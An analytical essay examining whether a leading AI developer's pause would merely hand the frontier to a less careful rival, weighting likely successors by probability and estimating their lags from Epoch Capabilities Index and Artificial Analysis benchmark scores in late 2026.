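# Which developer would take over the AI frontier if the leader paused

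## The argument that a paused leader is replaced

A few companies build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A company trains a model on data for weeks or months, using huge numbers of specialised chips, and then releases it, usually by selling access over the internet. Some of these companies warn that later models could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control, and people regularly ask them why they don't stop.

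A common objection to a pause is the replaceability argument, which holds that stopping would achieve nothing because a rival would do whatever the paused company left undone. Stating this precisely takes three terms. The frontier means the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given date, released or not. The leader is the developer whose best model is at the frontier, and two or more developers can tie. For example, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* in November 2026 that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied on one combined benchmark and three points apart on another. The successor is the developer, or group of developers, that would hold the frontier if the leader paused.

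### The premises

Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The leader pauses.
2. Soon afterwards a rival reaches the capability that the leader would have reached.
3. The rival limits the risks of its models less strictly than the leader would have.
4. So the same capability arrives at about the same time with weaker protections, and the pause has made things worse.

Without the third premise, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that a pause changes little. People easily confuse the two versions. A fast rival is enough to support the claim that a pause is pointless, but a developer claiming that a pause is dangerous also needs evidence about how that particular rival behaves.

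"Soon" in the second premise doesn't specify how far the closest rival trails the leader, and that gap limits how long a pause can delay the frontier. Suppose the leader would finish a new model in January and its closest rival trails by five months. If the leader never trains the model, the capability arrives in June, five months later than it otherwise would have. If the leader stops for six weeks and then carries on, the rival never gets in front, and the frontier advances six weeks later. If two developers are tied, a pause by only one of them causes no delay.

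That arithmetic assumes the rival's speed would stay the same, but a pause could change it in either direction. A rival that copies the leader's methods may slow down when there is less to copy, and a rival that sees an opening may spend more to speed up. The argument also assumes that the rival's level of caution and the behaviour of governments would stay the same, and much of the disagreement is about whether a pause would change them.

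### Who has relied on it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written the argument into its safety rules, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks that it first published in September 2023. In the changelog, Anthropic describes the October 2024 edition as maintaining a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on many developers and it controls only one of them.

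In the central passage, Anthropic supposes that "one AI developer paused development to implement safety measures while others moved forward" without strong protections of their own. It writes that this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. It kept the passage almost word for word in a later edition.

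The passage names no rival, and its claim about pace is too strong. The developer next in line would set the pace, whether or not it is careless, rather than a careless one that trails by two years. The point about safety research also depends on how long the pause lasts, since a company that stops training for six weeks can still study its existing models.

In an appendix, Anthropic lists two situations in which it would still delay development and release. In the first, it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second premise then fails, because no competitor is ready to take over. In the second situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The third premise then fails, because the successor would be careful, and Anthropic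 promises to match or exceed those competitors before going ahead.

Anthropic sets a high threshold for "highly capable", which for now means a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year. When the evidence about rivals is unclear, as it usually is, neither promise applies, and Anthropic would have to use its best judgement, with no commitment to stop.

The policy does set conditions for using rivals' behaviour as a justification. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its own models add relatively little to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on this argument to go ahead while the absolute risk across the industry is high, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards. If the analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit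 Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve the report. But it is disputed whether the risks from rivals are unavoidable, and the leader's own conduct may be one of their causes.

Readers disagreed about how much Anthropic had given up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant quoted an earlier description of this kind of commitment ("if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development") and thought it odd to read it as making an exception when rivals don't delay. The same participant pointed out that the earlier text already raised the concern that "irresponsible actors" would rush ahead while responsible ones kept their word. So the fear of replacement is older than version 3.0, even if the exemption is new. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI judged it better to be honest about constraints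 than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice. It also feared that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would further lower the standards that Anthropic's policy cites as its justification.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made the argument in other forms. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The feared successor in the policy is any developer with weak protections, whereas in the essay it is a state. These candidates trail the leader by different amounts, and evidence that one of them is reckless doesn't show that it would be next. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible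 and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to think AI could not be built safely. This exception is consistent with the argument, because if nobody can build AI safely, the leader's extra care is worth nothing and the third premise fails.

Amodei's other argument is that a leader can influence its rivals. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company pushes others to develop AI carefully by showing that doing so can succeed commercially. Recruitment is one way this happens. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterwards. On this account, if the leader steps back, a less careful rival takes the lead and no company ahead of it is pushing it to raise its standards.

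Amodei's strongest statement of the point came on 21 October 2026, in a reply to a critic on the social network X that Mowshowitz reprints at length. Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is ...". Constantin's news report on the exchange, *I take responsibility* (2026), paraphrased this as a strategy that only works from the frontier. Amodei's claim was weaker, and in a footnote to the November essay he conceded that the race to the top works "to some extent" for a company that is not in front. The difference matters for the case against pausing. If a company lost its influence as soon as it lost first place, even a brief loss of the lead would do serious harm, but if its influence declined gradually, it could trade some of it for time.

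### The case against

The critic was Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. After Anthropic's draft AI bill leaked and caused a backlash, Calvin complained on 19 October that the company's response was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter, and he gave nine criticisms to support this.

Four of them concern speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of that power to speed up AI research, and the company's report that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two concern rules, namely version 3.0 and a second, weaker compliance framework that, Calvin says, puts no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. The other three are a letter to Congress that played down hacking incidents involving Claude, the draft bill itself, and the comment "you can't do safety from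 second place", which he attributes to Anthropic without naming the speaker.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reply, Amodei treated the first four items on Calvin's list as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, defended the two rule changes as necessary flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. He also listed choices that had lost the company money or position, including withholding its Mythos models from general release from February to June 2026. His list is evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for the sake of caution, but it does not address the four items on speed, which I take to be the most damaging part of Calvin's list.

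If a leader spends heavily to push the frontier forward, its rivals speed up to keep pace. The leader therefore causes part of the speed that the second premise attributes to the rivals alone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races at once, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He considers this not worth it because he thinks Anthropic's idea of safe practice is still badly inadequate, and because a firm can set an example "from second (or co-first) place". He is also slightly skeptical of the recruitment story, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for. Amodei grants that being ahead speeds up the field. He and Mowshowitz disagree about how much extra influence first place brings and how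 much extra speed it causes, and neither offers a measurement.

Some people who fear extinction from AI argue that a frontier company should close rather than pause, and say publicly that it is closing because nobody knows how to make its product safe. They think governments would find that hard to ignore, and that other companies, several of which say they would slow down if the rest did, would see that one was willing to go first. One objection is that a careful company that closes can do no more safety research. They reply that it could spend its remaining money on that research, using existing models or access agreed with other developers. A stronger objection is that outsiders would probably take the closure seriously only if OpenAI or Anthropic did it. If a smaller, loss-making developer closed, its explanation would look like an excuse.

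Even supporters of a closure don't expect it to bring about a general slowdown. But they are right that the replacement argument is weak where it assumes everyone else would carry on as before. The reaction to Amodei's September essay is weak evidence both ways, since publishing an essay is a much smaller step than a closure. According to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*, the heads of OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company quickly embraced his call to slow down, while President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

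### Three kinds of pause

"Pause" covers several different acts, and a rival gains something different from each.

| Kind | What the developer stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Training new models, or starting to | Sales of existing models |
| Release hold | Offering a new model to the public | Training, and use of the model inside the company |
| Full halt | Training and release of new models, for a long or open-ended period | At most, sales of existing models |

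Anthropic provided examples of the first two kinds of pause in late 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company delayed pre-training (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Its plan to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones is neither kind of pause, since training and sales both continue.

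A company that pauses training keeps its customers, and loses the frontier only if the pause outlasts its lead. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the month in which its delayed training was due to start, according to Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. The critic also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date, so we have only Anthropic's word that training was delayed. A company that holds back a release may still lead with the best model in existence, but it loses customers to rivals whose models people can buy. Only a full halt gives up both the customers and the frontier, so the replaceability argument fits that case best.

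### The candidates

Five American developers are the main candidates to lead or to replace the leader: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta and Musk's xAI, which some reports call SpaceXAI. All five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Other candidates include Chinese developers such as Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and Zhipu, which makes GLM. Some developers, in China and elsewhere, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and they cannot take these models back after release.

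Whether the argument holds for a given pause depends on which developer would take over the frontier, how soon it would get there compared with how long the pause lasts, and how many developers would arrive. Which developer it is matters because the third premise is only about that developer's care. The number matters because a single rival can slow down, while three that arrive within weeks of each other may feel that they can't.

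## Why the comparison is with the likely successor, not the average rival

The third premise, that a rival would be less careful, compares the leader with whichever developer holds the frontier after the pause. This is easy to confuse with a comparison between the leader and its rivals in general. Most of those rivals would never take over, so finding weak protections at several of them doesn't show that a careful leader's pause would hand the technology to a reckless developer.

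The principle of comparing with the likely successor comes from the ethics of career choice. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in a poor country. Charity jobs attract many applicants, so if she declined, someone else would take the post and might save nine. Taking the job would therefore save one more life a week. The comparison is with the person the charity would actually hire. An average over all applicants would be lower, because it would include people the charity would never choose, and it would make Sophie look harder to replace than she is.

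MacAskill assumes that the charity chooses well, so the runner-up does the job nearly as well as Sophie. That assumption doesn't carry over to AI companies. The charity selects for the ability to save lives, which is also what MacAskill counts. A company reaches the frontier by building capable models, and we can infer little from that about how careful it is. The successor could be almost as careful as the leader or far less so.

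MacAskill also discusses a case, devised by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which the replacement is much worse. George can take a job in a chemical weapons factory, and if he refuses, someone else will do the work with far more zeal. His refusal would then lead to more weapons, although Williams thought George's moral commitments still gave him a strong reason to refuse.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that helped spread the idea of replaceability, later worried about careless uses of it. Its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) tells readers who meet the argument to ask for details, and says that anyone who wants to be confident of having little impact needs "much more detailed analysis", of the kind the charity had done for doctors. For an AI company, that means naming the rivals and estimating each one's chance of taking the lead.

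### Weighting the rivals

Care here means how strictly a developer limits the risks of its models, on a single scale from 0 to 100. Write c₀ for the leader's care, and c₁, c₂ and so on for the care of each rival. Let pᵢ be the probability that rival i holds the frontier after the pause. Assume for now that the paused leader loses the frontier, so that the rivals' probabilities add up to 1. The expected care of the replacement is then:

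p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

The loss of care is c₀ minus that sum. A plain average over n rivals is the same sum with every probability set to 1/n. It gives the right answer if every rival is equally likely to take over, and otherwise it is right only by coincidence.

An example with hypothetical companies and scores shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The leader scores 60, and rivals A, B, C, D and E score 58, 55, 30, 20 and 12.

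| Who takes over | Expected care of the replacement | Loss of care |
|---|---|---|
| Each rival is equally likely | 35 | 25 |
| A, for certain | 58 | 2 |
| A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3, C with 0.1 | 54.3 | 5.7 |
| E, for certain | 12 | 48 |

If A is the most likely successor, the plain average overstates the loss by a factor of more than four, while considering only A understates it. In the third row, C has only a 10% chance of taking over but accounts for 3 of the 5.7 points because it is 30 points less careful than the leader. Moving another 5% of probability from A to E would raise the loss to 8. Anyone using this method therefore needs to consider unlikely successors carefully if those developers are careless enough.

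The correction can also make a pause look worse, as in the last row. If the firm right behind the leader is the most reckless, using the average rival understates the loss by about half. Anthropic's claim that the least careful companies would set the pace holds only in a case like this one.

The 2026 LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* comes close to making explicit the point that an AI company should be compared with the next-best one. The writer imagines Anthropic stopping work on more capable models for three months and putting everything into safety. The writer thinks OpenAI and Google DeepMind would come under enormous pressure to follow. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers might be less inclined to, but the writer sees little danger that they would catch up significantly in so short a time.

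In terms of the formula, the post gives the least cooperative companies a low probability because of the length of the pause, and the probabilities do depend on that length. Only the nearest rivals have a chance of taking the lead during a three-month pause, but over three years a company that is now far behind could buy chips, hire staff and reach the frontier. The comparison should therefore include more candidates for a long pause than for a short one.

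The successor also leaves its old position empty, which complicates the comparison. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls the comparison between a person and their one replacement the "Simple Analysis", and criticises it because the replacement would otherwise have been doing something else. Someone then fills the place the replacement left, and so on down a chain, which Todd calls the "Iteration Effect".

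At the frontier, the chain of successors matters if the leader is not the only source of danger. Suppose that the leader halts for good and that any of the top three developers could cause a catastrophe. Before the halt, the top three score 60, 58 and 55, averaging 57.7. Afterwards they score 58, 55 and 30, averaging 47.7. The average falls by 10 points because C moves into third place, whereas comparing the leader with A alone shows a loss of only 2. The number of developers that can cause serious harm therefore matters as well as their order.

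If a developer closed, its staff would also move elsewhere. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to join the company partly by imagining the AI industry with and without it. He felt worse about the industry without it, but added in a footnote that anyone making this comparison should consider what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might make a rival faster and others might make it more careful, so the rivals' scores could change after a closure.

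### How much time a pause buys

The comparison involves delay as well as care, because a pause can hold back the frontier, as in the earlier example of a leader five months ahead. Suppose the leader would reach some level of capability at time T, and its closest rival trails by g months. If the leader pauses for P months, it reaches that level at T + P, and the rival, if it keeps its pace, reaches it at T + g. The frontier reaches that level when the first of them does, so the delay is the smaller of P and g.

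If the pause (P months) is shorter than the lead (g months), the leader stays in front with a lead of g − P months. No successor takes over, so there is no loss of care to calculate. If the pause is longer than the lead, the rival draws level after g months, and the rest of the pause puts the leader behind without delaying the frontier any further. The leader resumes work P − g months behind and stays there if both then work at the same pace. For example, a developer with a one-month lead that pauses for three months delays the frontier by one month and comes back two months behind.

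In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean slowing down unilaterally without falling behind. He says that "you only have as much time as your lead has bought you", and that this may not be much time if everyone is racing ahead, even to get a lead they can later burn. He also considers "dropping out of the race", in which a developer stops even though it will fall behind, and points out that the developers who stay in still pose the risks it wanted to avoid.

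A comment under *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, another LessWrong post, expresses the rule as a policy. The commenter imagines that Anthropic has a two-month lead and learns that its current model is dangerous. The commenter reads version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy as requiring a delay until the company either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or has used up its lead. Such a pause never lets a less careful successor take over, because it cannot outlast the lead, but it also lasts two months at most, even if the problem takes longer to solve.

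If the leader is g months ahead of its likely successor, pausing alone delays the frontier by at most g months, however long the pause lasts. A developer with a one-month lead can therefore delay it by no more than a month. But a narrow lead also means that the successor is already nearly as capable, since its best model today is about as good as the leader's best model was g months ago.

If the leader is only slightly ahead, a lone pause gains too little time to justify it on that ground, and critics cannot object that it gives a rival a dangerous ability, because the rival would soon have had that ability anyway. The case for or against pausing then depends on how careful the successor is compared with the leader, and on how the pause influences what others do. If the leader is far ahead, the pause can gain a useful amount of time, and the successor's care matters only if the pause lasts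 longer than the lead.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how many points of care a month of delay is worth. If the leader is two months ahead and pauses for longer than that, the weighted loss of 5.7 points makes the pause worthwhile if each month is worth more than about 2.9 points. With the plain average, which gives a loss of 25 points, each month would have to be worth more than 12.5. Any actual rate would be a guess, but the choice of comparison changes the answer for anyone whose guess lies between 2.9 and 12.5.

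The rule's weakest assumption is that the rival's pace stays the same. Suppose the leader is three months from finishing its next model when it pauses for over a year, and the rival is four months behind. At its usual pace, the rival builds an equally capable model in seven months, so the pause delays that capability by four months. If the rival slows to half its usual pace, it takes fourteen months, and the delay is eleven. If it works 25% faster, it takes 5.6 months, and the delay is 2.6. The effect is large because the change of pace applies to all the work the rival has left, including the progress the leader would have made first.

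The rule also treats every month as equally useful. A developer can use a given lead only once, and time is probably more useful when models are more dangerous and researchers can study the dangers directly. Some people who want AI to slow down therefore oppose an early pause by one careful company, since it would have no lead left when it mattered most. But if the company waits, a rival could close the gap before the company uses its lead.

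A release hold doesn't move the frontier, so the calculation is about when the public gets access. The delay is the length of the hold or the time until a rival sells an equally capable model, whichever is shorter.

### Where the scores can mislead

Developers who use the replaceability argument usually assume that they are more careful than whoever would replace them. If the leader scores 58 for care and the likely successor scores 60, the loss is −2, and a pause long enough for the successor to take over raises the level of care at the frontier.

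Carlsmith makes the same allowance in a numerical example about a race between two countries. If you build superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction, and if your competitor does, the chance is 60%. Given that the competitor is going ahead anyway, you have a strong reason to go first, since that lowers the risk and gives you the outcome you prefer. If you are the less safe of the two, Carlsmith says, you have to weigh the extra risk of extinction against your wish to win, and the argument becomes more complicated. (His example changes again if the competitor would hold back too.)

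Carlsmith also says that everyone keeps racing partly because each side expects its own development to be safer than its competitor's. At most one of two rivals can be right about this. The leader's score for itself is therefore the least trustworthy number in the formula, and an outsider's score is better, even though it may be out of date.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and then Google DeepMind. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was pausing some model work over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were solid enough for it to continue without slowing down. OpenAI had just found potentially critical cybersecurity risks in Astra, its upcoming model, which gave it a strong reason to stop.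 The pause therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI was the more careful company, but it does show that a ranking of general practices may not predict which company will stop in a particular month.

A second difficulty is that a company's care may depend on its position. The formula should use the score a rival would have after taking the lead, which nobody has observed yet. MacAskill takes seriously the objection that an idealist who enters a lucrative profession may absorb the values of wealthy colleagues and stop giving money away. A company that takes the lead could similarly become less careful as it gains investors and customers who expect it to stay ahead. It could also become more careful, because it would no longer be rushing to catch up.

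Anthropic's own safety rules depend on its position in the race. It plans to at least match competitors whose protections are strong, so *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a hostile commentary, is too harsh in reading the rules as a commitment to safety only while Anthropic leads. But neither commitment would bind Anthropic if it were second behind a careless leader, so a score based on its conduct as leader would overstate its care in second place.

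The scores also affect one another. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists six companies whose safety frameworks let them compare their models' risk with that of competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. GovAI warns that if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker protections, these companies may lower their own. A careless successor would then reduce care at several other companies too, and the true loss would be larger than the formula gives. A successor as careful as A would cause hardly any of this extra loss.

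A third omission makes the loss look too large. The formula counts only the care of the developer in front and ignores any influence the paused leader still has. Amodei concedes that a company not in front has some influence, and Mowshowitz thinks it could be considerable. If the paused leader keeps a fifth of its influence over how careful the frontier developer is, the expected care is 0.8 × 54.3 + 0.2 × 60, or about 55.4, and the loss falls from 5.7 to about 4.6.

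Carlsmith suggests that a company that drops out could still have influence by putting more of its resources into safety research and publishing the results, though it would do the work from behind the frontier. He also thinks companies like Anthropic are unusually well placed to model good practice, show the public examples of alarming model behaviour and argue for regulation. But he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would badly damage its business, as a long pause would.

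The most serious objection is that risk may not rise smoothly as care falls. Suppose a catastrophe happens if and only if the frontier developer's care is below some threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, a developer's chance of clearing it equals its score, and the weighted formula correctly shows that the chance of avoiding catastrophe drops from 60% to 54.3%. Someone who has no idea how much care is enough can therefore use the formula unchanged.

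Someone who has some idea where the threshold lies may get a very different answer. If it lies somewhere between 55 and 60, the leader is certain to clear it, A has a 60% chance, and B and C have none. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the change of leader then cuts the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe from 100% to 36%, a much larger loss than 5.7 points. If the threshold is below 30, all four developers clear it, and the change of leader doesn't affect the risk.

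In the discussion under *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one participant argues that it doesn't much matter who leads by considering the two extremes of how hard alignment could be. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. If solving it only takes a smart enough AI, the new leader will solve it too, because no company wants to lose control of its own AI. If it is really hard, it makes no difference which company causes the catastrophe.

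That leaves out the cases where the leader is careful enough and the successor is not. The number of such cases depends on the successor. If it is A, the change of leader would matter only if the threshold were between 58 and 60. If it is E, the change would matter if the threshold were anywhere between 12 and 60.

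## Reading the candidates' position from their models

To name the likely successor and estimate how many months it trails the leader, a forecaster can start with the models each developer has released. Researchers test these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed marking rules. No benchmark covers everything a general-purpose model does, so two organisations each combine many benchmarks into one score.

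### How the two indices work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It draws on more than 50 benchmarks, some of which Epoch runs itself, while others come from developers or from the people who made the test. Epoch assumes that each model has one underlying level of capability, and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and it estimates all of these together. The score it expects from a model of capability C on a benchmark of difficulty d and slope s follows a logistic curve:

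expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 166 should score about 77% and a model at 169 about 86%. If the difficulty were 140, both would score above 99%, leaving almost no difference between them. Hard benchmarks therefore provide most of the information about the leaders. The method also lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same tests, as long as other models took both sets.

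The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. A gain of ten points should mean the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks, and it re-estimates every score when new results come in, so old scores change slightly. Two scores are comparable if they come from the same edition.

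Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, uses a simpler method for its Intelligence Index. Version 4.0 was an average of ten benchmarks, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*. Version 5.0.1 uses nine, including tests of office work, coding and scientific work. When the best models get close to full marks on a test, the firm replaces it with a harder one, which changes every model's average.

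It did this several times in about a week in September 2026. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, gives the scores of the two leading models on three successive versions.

| Version | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 61 | 66 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 55 | 57 | 2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

Neither model had changed, but Artificial Analysis had dropped a science test that the best models had nearly mastered, added tests of software work and office automation, and raised the share of questions it keeps secret from 20% to 45%. Secret questions make it harder for developers to train their models for the test. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the same OpenAI model a score of 57 on the current version.

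Subtracting a score on one version from a score on another is therefore meaningless. Even the gap between the same two models depends on the version. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, on version 4.2 and six points higher on version 4.3.

### From points to months

The ECI suits the conversion better because its scale stays almost fixed. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then, Epoch AI finds, the top score has risen in a straight line by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. Dividing 365 days by 14 gives about 26 days for each point, so:

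lag in days ≈ 26 × (leader's score − rival's score)

On 23 October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sharing first place at 169. The lags that follow are:

| Model | ECI | Points behind | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 0 | none |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 168 | 1 | 26 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google), Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | 3 | 78 days |

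By this measure Google was about two and a half months behind. As a check, the lag can also be counted from the date the frontier first reached the rival's score. Fable 5.1, which has the same score as Argon, came out in early September, and Google gave Argon to selected partners on 30 September. The lag was therefore about a month, or six weeks counting to Argon's public release on 13 October.

Looking back measures how long ago the frontier was at the rival's current level. The conversion estimates how long the rival needs to reach the leader's current level, which the earlier formula for the delay from a pause requires. The two results would agree if the frontier rose smoothly, but it jumped in early September, so Argon came soon after the first models at its level and was still some way below the best one.

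The two methods agree much better for Meta and xAI. In Epoch's data from 1 September, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5, while xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored 155.2. The conversion gives lags of about five and a half months for xAI and just over six for Meta. The frontier first passed both scores on 5 February, about six months before xAI and Meta released these models in August. A stronger release from either company would shorten its lag.

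Google's best model in early September was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 157, 12 points or about ten months behind GPT-6 Astra. Within weeks, Google's Argon reduced the gap to three points. Flash is Google's line of smaller models, and the company can't have done ten months of work in that time, so the earlier gap probably reflected what it had released more than what it could build.

### The November models

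By mid-November the best ECI score was 173, according to a figure on Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page, which doesn't name the model. That was four points above the October leaders and five above Epoch's trend line for the date, but within the range where Epoch expected 90% of new leaders to fall.

The Artificial Analysis index ranks the newest models. Many have effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers. The highest are "max" and "xhigh".

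| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), max | 9 November | 65 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | 9 November | 62 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google), xhigh | 18 November | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), high | 10 November | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), max | early September | 57 |

The score of 65 comes from PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Mowshowitz pointed out on 27 November, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that Anthropic leads only at max effort and that the top models tie at 62 at xhigh. Google's scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), which ranks Neon third behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

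The index doesn't support some late-November press reports that put Google in front, which compared Neon with Claude Opus 5.5 and left out Fable 5.2. The closest Google comes to a lead is on the separate Coding Agent Index, where Neon scored 59 and both Claude models scored 58, but a one-point lead on a coding test doesn't show that Google leads the frontier as a whole.

No long-run rate exists for converting these points into months, but the two OpenAI models allow a rough estimate. OpenAI gained five points in about 75 days, or one point every 15 days. At that pace, Neon is about two weeks behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and Fable 5.2 is two weeks to two months behind it, depending on the effort setting. This estimate rests on one developer and two models, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

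Meta was further back on this index too. Its Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on version 4.3 in September, two points below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. So Meta trailed by at least three months.

Amodei has estimated that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. This autumn's scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google support his estimate, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) likewise found that the gap between top models was shrinking. The estimate understates the gap for Meta and xAI, which were five or six months behind in August. Meta had been further behind earlier, when it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 almost 12 points, or about ten months, below the frontier.

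### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024 and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

In a pause, the leading company matters, and it changes less often than the leading model. In Epoch's September data, 17 models also set a new record over that period, but only nine came from a different company than the previous record holder. OpenAI held first place for all but about six weeks of the 21 months from September 2024 to June 2026, often by replacing its own model.

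Those nine changes allow a rough test of whether the ranking predicts a successor. In six of them, the company that took the lead had been in second place just before. Anthropic came from third in June 2024. Google came from fourth in March 2025, when it was 6.5 points behind, and from fifth in November 2025, when it was 4.5 points behind. So the runner-up is the best single guess, but giving it a 95% chance would have been badly overconfident. Nine cases are few, and the companies were sometimes nearly tied. In November 2025, about one point separated second place from fifth.

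Even the list of lead changes depends on the edition of the scores. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had passed GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, giving Anthropic the lead for the first time since 2024. When Epoch analysed the lead changes, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. In the September edition Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.5 to 161.7. Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, and says several leads would have lasted longer if it counted only differences larger than the margin of error.

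The rankings remained unsettled in the autumn. OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top of the ECI in October, while Argon brought Google closer than it had been since February. In November, PYMNTS reported that Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 a day before Google released Carbon, so any lead Google had lasted days at most. OpenAI then took second place on 17 November. The next day, Google released Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model since 30 September by the count in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026).

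### What the scores miss

**Measurement error.** The gaps between the leaders are about as large as the uncertainty in their scores. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a span of more than five months at 26 days a point. If the October scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the three-point gap between Argon and the leaders has a 90% range of about −1.5 to 7.5 points. Google could then have been anywhere from six weeks ahead to six months behind, with roughly a one-in-seven chance of being ahead. The errors probably aren't fully independent, since the models share many tests, so the true range may be narrower.

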